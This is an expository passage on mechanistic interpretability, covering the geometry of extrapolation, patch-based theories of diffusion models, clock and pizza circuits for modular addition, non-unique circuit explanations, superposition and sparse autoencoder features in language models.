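In many dimensions, it is unclear what it means for a new example to lie between training examples. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a standard geometric definition. A new example counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training set, meaning it is a weighted average of training examples with no negative weights. For the parabola, the hull is the range from −3 to 3. A photograph lies outside the hull if even one pixel is brighter than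 in every training photograph, or if any weighted sum of its pixels is more extreme than in all of them. There are so many such sums that almost every new photograph is more extreme on at least one, and so lies outside the hull.

For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training examples only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. With d = 100, that is about 11 trillion examples. ImageNet has roughly a million training photographs, each represented by 150,528 numbers.

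Balestriero and colleagues tested whether networks interpolate between their own activations instead of between pixels, as a defender of interpolation could argue. They used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and a layer with 512 activations. When they looked at only 10 of these, at least 90% of test images fell inside the hull. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR. With all 512, it would be practically zero.

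By this definition, image classifiers extrapolate almost all the time, and often do it well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an input lies inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will succeed on it. This doesn't refute Hasson and colleagues, who meant new cases with many similar examples around them. A new photograph of a cat can lie outside the hull and still look much like the cat photographs in the training set. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds that all test images lie outside the hull, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

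A looser version of Elton's claim therefore still holds: networks do well on inputs near their training data and badly on inputs far from it. But which inputs count as near depends on what a network has learned to compare. The pair 1,000 and 7 is far in size from any pair of numbers below 10, yet it is no harder for the network that measures distance.

### Image generators that assemble patches

An account close to Elton's predicts in detail the images that some diffusion models generate. These models learn to remove noise that researchers have added to training images. To make a new image, they start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps.

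For any training set, there is an exact formula for the best possible noise remover. It compares the noisy image x with every training image φ and outputs a weighted average of the training images. Leaving aside a rescaling, each image's weight is proportional to

exp(−‖x − φ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − φ‖ is the distance between the two images and σ² is the amount of noise. Take two training images of one pixel each, with black as −1 and white as 1, and a noisy pixel of 0.2. If σ² is 1, white gets 60% of the weight and the average is about 0.2. If σ² is 0.1, white gets 98% and the average is 0.96. As the noise shrinks, the output settles on a single training image, so a generator that met its objective perfectly could only copy.

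Real generators make new images, so they must not fully optimize their objective. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derive an explanation from two limits on convolutional networks. Such a network computes each pixel from a small patch around it (locality) and treats a patch the same way wherever it appears (equivariance). Under these limits, the best noise remover follows the same formula but compares patches instead of whole images. Different parts of the picture can then come to match patches from different training images and positions, forming a mosaic.

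If the training set contains only one all-black and one all-white image, the original formula can generate only those two images. With patches of 3 × 3 pixels, the patch version can generate any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with image size.

Kamb and Ganguli ran their formula and the trained networks from the same starting noise and compared the finished images. They measured the match by r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. In their detailed results, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96 across two network designs and four collections of small images. (The abstract gives 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each collection.) The formula needs no training, but they had to measure the patch size at each stage in the trained networks. The patches shrink to less than about 5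 pixels across near the end. The networks sometimes produce trousers with three legs, and the formula produces the same mistakes. The small patches explain why, since distant parts of the picture can each become a leg regardless of how many legs form elsewhere.

This is an impressive prediction, but it isn't yet a mechanistic explanation in the sense of the first section. Kamb and Ganguli rightly describe their formula as completely interpretable, but they derived it from the data, the objective and two properties of the architecture, without tracing what the neurons do. A trained network has no stored list of patches to search through, so it must reach similar outputs by other steps. The match therefore supports the formula's behavioural faithfulness but doesn't settle its explanatory faithfulness. The formula is also a success for meta-level explanation, because it predicts individual images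 and not just general tendencies.

Other researchers dispute both the fit and the cause. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, tested several formulas against their own trained networks:

| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA-HQ) | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli's patches | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Best linear filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
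| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second network, trained from a different start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

These r² values are averages rather than medians and come from different networks, which may explain part of the large gap from Kamb and Ganguli's results. Even the best formula predicts a network much less accurately than another copy of the network does.

Lukoianov and colleagues argue that networks rely on small patches because neighbouring pixels in photographs are correlated, not because of convolution. Transformers, which can attend to the whole image, learn to rely on similar patches. The researchers also added a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every training image. A convolutional network trained on these images came to rely on pixels in the shape of a W, many of them far apart. In a revised summary of the paper, they say the architecture's main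 role is to capture patterns already in the data.

The architecture can still determine whether a network copies. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained versions of one convolutional design on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard version, with three pooling layers (which shrink the image so that later layers cover more of it at once), made fairly realistic new faces. With four pooling layers, it mostly reproduced training photographs, and with two, it produced badly distorted faces. Using fewer filters made the images blurry, even though each output pixel still depended on a patch of the same size. So neither the data nor the patch size alone explains the results.

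Patch matching also becomes less accurate as the patches grow. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to images whose pixels take only a few values. On CIFAR-10 with eight values, the formula and the trained network agreed on the most likely value of a pixel 92% of the time for 3 × 3 patches, 89% for 5 × 5 and 82% for 7 × 7. There are 8⁹ (about 134 million) possible 3 × 3 patches but 8⁴⁹ possible 7 × 7 patches, so the training images contain only a tiny fraction of the larger ones. Agreement improved with more training images. Where close matches are rare, the network must be doing something the formula doesn't describe, and a general rule would be most useful there.

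Patches explain less of a generator's output when the generator has attention layers. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with such a generator and found a median r² of 0.77, against 0.48 for the formula that only copies. Many of the generator's images looked like the predicted mosaic with a recognisable object carved out of it.

### Research-level mathematics and what it shows about mechanism

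Language models now solve problems that seem to require more than interpolating between examples. According to Nguyen, current AI systems can solve research-level problems in mathematics.

A model that solves a problem with no published solution cannot have looked up the answer. If "no hope of extrapolating" means that systems built on deep networks cannot reach correct results far from their training examples, each such success is evidence against the claim.

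A correct proof tells us much less about how the network works, because checking it tests the argument and not the computation that found it. A long proof consists of small steps, many of which may resemble steps in existing proofs. A system that combines familiar steps, and uses a checker to discard those that fail, could produce proofs very different from those in its training data, much as the patch formula makes new images from pieces of old ones. Local matching alone would hardly be enough, though. Three-legged trousers appear in generated images when each part fits its neighbours but nothing keeps track of the whole, and a proof with that kind of fault would fail the check.

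Nguyen points out that AI systems have also asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A network that always applied the rule for comparing decimals would not make this mistake, so success at hard mathematics doesn't imply that a network follows general rules in easy cases. Nguyen also distinguishes two views of understanding. If understanding consists in performing well, solving research-level problems is strong evidence of it. If it depends on the right internal processes, showing that a network understands would require tracing its computation, as researchers have done for a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock.

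## A network that adds on a clock, and the several explanations that fit it

Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and then worked out how it did so. Their account is the best-known complete mechanistic explanation of a trained network.

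The network had one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. It received two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on about 3,830 (30%) of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step and so favours solutions with small weights.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs, so it had memorised its examples. Its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low for thousands more passes through the training data (epochs), then rose to nearly 100% around epoch 10,000. Power and colleagues had reported such late jumps in 2022 and called them grokking.

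The nearest-neighbour method from the previous section would not produce this result, because it would usually copy a wrong answer. The pairs closest to (7, 8), such as (7, 9) and (6, 8), all have a different sum.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles, as a clock face does. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/P. The algorithm has four steps:

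1. Represent *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, and *b* by those of wb.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when *c* is the right answer.
4. Repeat this for several frequencies and add up the scores.

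On an ordinary clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240 degrees. The first identity gives (−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0, and the second gives (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.866)(−0.866) = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, which is three o'clock. This is correct, since 7 + 8 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3.

The right answer, 3, scores 1, but the wrong answer 4 is only 30 degrees away and scores 0.87. A second frequency helps separate them. With k = 5, each hour is 150 degrees, so 3 scores 1 again but 4 scores −0.87. The totals are 2 for the right answer and 0 for 4. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 1 and 5, with a total of 1 each. The network that added modulo 113 relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

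### Testing the explanation by ablation

For some of the evidence, the researchers took the table of weights that turns the MLP neurons' activations into scores for the answers and split it into waves of different frequencies. The cosine and sine waves of the five key frequencies reproduced the table with a remainder of less than 0.55% of its size. A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency.

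A formula can fit a network's activations without describing what the network uses, so Nanda and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the loss.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of the scores that use the key frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the key frequencies | 0.00000012 |
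| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Without those ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability, which would produce a loss of about 4.73. Removing everything the explanation left out made the network slightly better. These results are much stronger evidence than a convincing picture of a neuron, because the explanation correctly predicted which parts the network needed.

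The network is also evidence against Elton's premise that deep networks do not extract general rules, because it found a rule from less than a third of the cases and applied that rule to all the others.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out a gap in this explanation. Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP layer's output fitted the algorithm, but not how its neurons computed that output. The paper proposes that the neurons do this together by numerical integration. Each neuron contributes something like one thin rectangle under a curve, and the output weights add up the rectangles to approximate the area, which gives the required cosine.

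### What happened before the jump

Once the researchers knew the five key frequencies, they could track how the algorithm developed during training. They measured the network's performance using only those frequencies, and its performance on the training pairs with those frequencies removed.

Until about epoch 1,400 the network memorised answers, and removing the key frequencies made little difference. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 its ordinary scores hardly changed, but it depended increasingly on those frequencies, even for pairs it had already memorised. The rule had therefore formed well before the accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, which happened between epoch 9,400 and about epoch 14,000, as the weights shrank sharply and the memorised answers faded.

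Weight decay explains why the network ended up using the rule. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but the rule needs smaller weights. Networks trained without weight decay or some similar pressure did not grok. With enough training data, there was no delay between success on the training pairs and success on the others. The weight-decay explanation is meta-level, and the researchers could check it in unusual detail because they already had a mechanistic one. They still could not predict when the jump would come.

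### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two nearly identical one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to give every position the same weight. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but the researchers concluded that the networks added them differently. They called the algorithm described above the clock and the alternative the pizza.

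The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 7 (210 degrees) and 8 (240 degrees) add up to 3, and the point halfway between them lies inside the circle in the direction of 225 degrees. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their halfway point lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. All pairs that add up to 3 have their halfway points on this line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which pair of opposite "slices" a point falls in.

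The score for an answer *c* is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance from the centre to the point halfway between the two numbers, and the second is the clock's score. The distance is 0.97 for 7 and 8 but 0 for 1 and 7, which are on opposite sides of the clock. The numbers 2 and 8 are also opposite each other, so the algorithm cannot tell this pair from 1 and 7, although their sums are 10 and 8. Several circles with different frequencies can together distinguish pairs that a single circle cannot.

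The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs together, which attention makes possible. The pizza algorithm needs only an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This may be why the network with fixed attention learned the pizza algorithm.

To test the difference, Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in the fixed-attention network. The pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. The network's accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed at particular differences between *a* and *b*, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91%, while the ordinary network's was 100%. Averaging also treats the two inputs alike, so a small change to either should affect a score in the same way. The measured similarity of these effects was 99% in the fixed-attention network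 and 33% in the ordinary one.

Other networks in the study ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and some did not use circles. Even for a task this simple, an explanation of one network may be wrong for another.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us split a sum modulo 12 into a sum modulo 3 and a sum modulo 4. For 7 + 8, these sums are 0 and 3 respectively. The numbers from 0 to 11 that leave no remainder when divided by 3 are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and those that leave 3 when divided by 4 are 3, 7 and 11. Only 3 is on both lists, so 7 + 8 is 3 modulo 12.

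Since 59 and 113 are prime, they cannot be split like this, but a neuron can still respond to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle. Each frequency puts the numbers in a different order, so the groups for several frequencies have little in common besides the right answer. In the earlier example, 3 and 4 are neighbours at frequency 1 and almost opposite each other at frequency 5.

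McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The counts in trained clock, pizza and plain MLP networks closely fitted a logarithmic curve. When the modulus was 66, a composite number, the networks also tended to use frequencies that divide it exactly.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, examined the weighted sums that reach the MLP neurons before ReLU. A pure clock would place these sums on the rim of a circle, because it has already added the angles, while a pizza would fill a disc. The researchers found nearly the same disc in one of Zhong's published clock networks and one of the pizza networks. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. They conclude that the pure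 clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

This changes the middle of Nanda's explanation, where the MLP layer had remained a black box. Every version has the angles at the start and the cosines at the end. It is less clear that the clock and the pizza are a single algorithm. Two networks can receive similar inputs at one layer and then process them differently, and Zhong and colleagues measured differences in the final scores. On McCracken's view, those are differences of implementation, like two programs that run the same algorithm with different data structures.

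What researchers find also depends on the mathematics they use. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime found a jumble of all frequencies, which suggested that multiplication was less interpretable than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the jumble came from using a form of wave analysis suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply 2 by 4, we can add the exponents and get 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7, the same as 8. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, they found that a network trained to multiply modulo 113 used only a few frequencies and added on a clock.

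### 45,543 readings of one small network

The clock and the pizza were explanations of different networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a single network with fixed weights has only one explanation. This differs from the Rashomon set problem, which involves many models. They chose networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations.

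Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An even smaller network, worked out by hand, shows what they were looking for:

- h₁ = ReLU(a + b)
- h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- output: h₁ − 2h₂

For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), h₁ is 0, 1, 1 and 2, and h₂ is 0, 0, 0 and 1. The outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which match XOR. A natural reading is that h₁ computes "a or b", h₂ computes "a and b", and the output is 1 if the first is true and the second is false.

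Méloux and colleagues tested such readings by three criteria that researchers commonly use:

- **Circuit error.** A circuit is a part of the network, and its error is the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the whole network once everything else is gone. A perfect circuit has an error of zero.
- **Consistency.** Each neuron in the circuit gets a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and a rule for which activations count as 1. The gates must fit together from layer to layer. If activations of h₁ above 1.5 count as 1, h₁ becomes a second "and" gate, but then no gate could produce XOR from h₁ and h₂, so this reading fails.
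- **Interchange intervention accuracy.** The researcher copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. For example, h₁ is 1 for the input (1, 0). Copying this value into the run for (0, 0) gives an output of 1, which is also what the algorithm gives if someone sets "a or b" to true and leaves "a and b" false. A perfect score is 1.

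In the larger XOR network, they found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

These totals count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two explanations, so the 45,543 explanations cover fewer than 45,543 different algorithms. But many of them do involve different algorithms, and all of them passed the test. The search was also incomplete because it did not consider gates spread over several neurons.

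Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

### Ways to narrow the choice

Part of the problem is that the usual test of a circuit, whether it reproduces the behaviour on its own, is weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two parts of a system, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A alone reproduces the behaviour, and so does B alone. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because they are the same size. But switching A off in the full system leaves the output unchanged, because B still produces it, and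 this contradicts the explanation that only A is responsible. Testing each part separately leaves only the explanation that includes both.

Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest stricter causal criteria, under which an explanation must account for both the parts of the network it includes and the parts it leaves out. In their own networks, preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates to one.

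Stricter causal tests need to limit how researchers match an algorithm to a network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They demonstrated this on language models with random weights, which could not correctly complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" (the answer is "Mary"). A sufficiently flexible translation still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

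This is the same kind of failure that Adebayo and colleagues found when they scrambled the weights behind heat maps. The translation performed the computation that the explanation attributed to the network. Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear translations, which read each variable from a fixed direction in the activations. But this assumes that networks store information that way, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a translation can be. They found that simpler translations became sufficient as training progressed, so the complexity needed may be informative.

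Another reply is to accept several explanations at different levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation. "It adds modulo 59" is correct for both of Zhong's networks, whatever one concludes about the clock and pizza algorithms. McCracken's algorithm is a coarser description at Marr's middle level. Explanations at different levels need not conflict, and the best one depends on its intended use.

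This settles much of the dispute about the clock and the pizza, but not the one about XOR, where Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the level and the purpose fixed and the explanations still conflicted. They mention a more pragmatic position, that the conflict doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for someone who wants to change an output, but not for someone who wants to know which of two algorithms is running, for example because the two would fail on different inputs. Explanatory faithfulness, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, also assumes that there is one correct account to match.

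### Proofs as a measure of understanding

An explanation can also be judged by how much work it saves in proving that a network performs well. Running Nanda's network on all 12,769 input pairs would prove that it is accurate, but would require no understanding of how it works. Someone who understood the network well enough to show that its scores depend only on the sum modulo 113 would need just 113 runs.

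*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) turns this idea into a method. A researcher converts an explanation into a program that checks the weights and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation should make the check fast and the guarantee close to the real accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee will be too low to be useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the method therefore rewards explanations that are both accurate and simple, and that it works for mechanistic explanations from any source.

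The researchers tried it on small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. Their proofs became shorter as they used more of what they understood about a network, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was noise. Real weights match a neat formula only approximately, and a proof has to allow for the worst case of every small deviation. These allowances add up, even though most of the deviations would probably cancel out.

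The method compares explanations, but more than one may be good, since two different accounts could support equally short proofs. It does expose accounts that explain nothing. *Modular addition without black-boxes* criticises Zhong and colleagues for giving such an account of the MLP layer, because they listed its output for every input, and that list is as long as the thing it describes.

### Why larger models are a different problem

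Modular addition is close to an ideal case for interpretation. The task has a short exact rule that mathematicians already understood, and a computer can check every input. Nanda and colleagues stress that their network used a single circuit and still took a great deal of manual work to analyze. Larger models use many more circuits for much harder tasks. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes mechanistic research as still limited to toy models or small fragments of larger ones.

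The clock network shows that a network can learn a rule and that people can find it. This answers part of Elton's case but not the premise about messiness, because there may be no comparably short rule for recognising a cat or continuing a conversation. Even in this small case, McCracken and colleagues do not know why networks switch from using every possible frequency to only a handful when they gain a second hidden layer or trainable representations of the numbers.

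Non-uniqueness, however, seems to carry over to larger models. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different circuits that do the same job in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of each group of neurons that seemed to produce a language model's answer to a question. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and rarer when it was confident.

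*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in how to search for a circuit and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. A company that had to explain its model to a regulator could therefore reach different conclusions from the same weights, depending on decisions its researchers might not think to report.

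## Sparse autoencoders and the features they find in language models

Nanda and colleagues could explain their clock network partly because most of its neurons followed a simple formula. In language models, a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons, called polysemantic, are poor units for an explanation because knowing that one is active tells a researcher little about the text. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find better units.

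### More features than neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and these directions are not all perpendicular to one another.

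The smallest useful example has three features and only two numbers to store them in. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the sum of the directions of all features present. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU. In symbols, the stored numbers are h = Wx and the readings are x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the columns of W are the three directions and b is a constant, here zero.

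If only feature 1 is present, the network stores (1, 0). The readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 0), which is exactly right. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the network stores (0.5, 0.87), and ReLU turns the readings 0.5, 0.5 and −1 into (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right features at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and every reading is zero.

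The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others. The average squared error, summed over the three features, is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The network could instead give features 1 and 2 a dimension each and always guess p for feature 3, with an error of p(1 − p). For p = 0.05, the triangle's error is about 0.004 and the alternative's is 0.048. For p = 0.5, they are 0.56 and 0.25, so the triangle is worse. The two errors are equal when p is one third.

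Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more than two, because they could not remove the negative readings.

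Real language models have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Most features of text are also rare. For instance, very few words refer to Martin Luther King.

The first of the two stored numbers in the triangle changes with all three features, so superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but it may not be their only cause. Bricken and colleagues consider a neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results applied to real networks, and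 a 2026 challenge to superposition as an account of neurons comes up in the next section.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, a second network might be able to learn those directions from examples. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. Its encoder takes a list of activations x and computes a strength for each of a large number of candidate features:

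fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here eᵢ and cᵢ are the weights and the constant that the encoder uses to detect feature i, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and b is another constant. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on each active feature, proportional to its strength, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The second term includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

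In the triangle, the activations (1, 0) equal direction 1 alone, but they also equal 1.5 times direction 1 plus half of each of the other two directions. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is λ for the first and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which uses a single feature.

The penalty also has the unwanted effect of weakening activations. With λ = 0.2, the loss for that single feature is lowest at an activation of 0.9 instead of 1, because the weaker activation adds 0.01 in error but lowers the penalty by 0.02. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call this shrinkage in *Scaling Monosemanticity* and believe it does significant harm.

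A second effect, called absorption, makes feature labels unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and both features have strength 1. Using them separately incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ, but a single "lion" feature that combines both directions incurs only 1.41λ. The general feature may then stay off for "lion", even though the word fits its label.

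Training doesn't label the features, so researchers label them the way they label neurons, from the texts that activate them. Bricken and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write and score the descriptions. Researchers can also change a feature's strength and see whether the model's output changes as the label suggests. This is the stronger test, because the autoencoder's training didn't use the model's outputs.

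### What the early autoencoders found

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, and looked most closely at an autoencoder with 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so nobody would have found the feature by looking at neurons one at a time.

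One member of the team also scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had independently developed much the same method.

Templeton and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The best-known feature activated for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model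 described itself as the bridge.

Another feature responded to errors in computer code. It activated when a variable named "right" was misspelled in three programming languages, but not when the word was misspelled in an English sentence. It also activated for division by zero. When the researchers raised its activation on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they lowered it on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the mistake. These interventions are much better evidence for the feature's label than a list of texts that activate it, because both raising and lowering the feature changed the output as expected from the label.

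The researchers chose these examples because they were easy to interpret. Even these features were less specific when weakly active, and the bridge feature responded a little to other San Francisco landmarks. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### One network, different features

Some researchers hoped that autoencoders would list all of a model's features, so that they could check, for example, that it would never lie. That would require a single correct list to exist. Paulo and Belrose tested whether it does by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed.

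They used a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and about 33,000 features per autoencoder. The order of the features is arbitrary, so they paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest overall similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

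The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, had 131,000 features each and shared 30% of them. Some of the features that appeared only once were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. So each autoencoder missed features that a researcher would want to know about.

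How many features the autoencoders share depends partly on their type. Paulo and Belrose mostly used a newer type, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features and needs no sparsity penalty. The older type, which uses the penalty, was more consistent. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of its features were shared, though with smaller autoencoders. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding more features reduced it. The last result gives reason to doubt that bigger autoencoders will converge on the true list of features.

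Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable picture in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and to predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect, and most responded to rare details of spelling or form. Unstable features from different runs also tended to lie in the same small regions of activation space, though their directions differed.

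The clock network shows how this can happen. It represents numbers as points on circles, and a circle has no natural starting point. One autoencoder might describe a 12-hour clock with directions at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and another with directions at 2, 6 and 10. Either set can reconstruct every hour. But the closest directions from the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's test would count no features as shared. Some of the disagreement between seeds is probably harmless in this way. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the distinct features from several runs and used them to build more stable autoencoders without losing reconstruction accuracy.

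### Interpretable features in random networks

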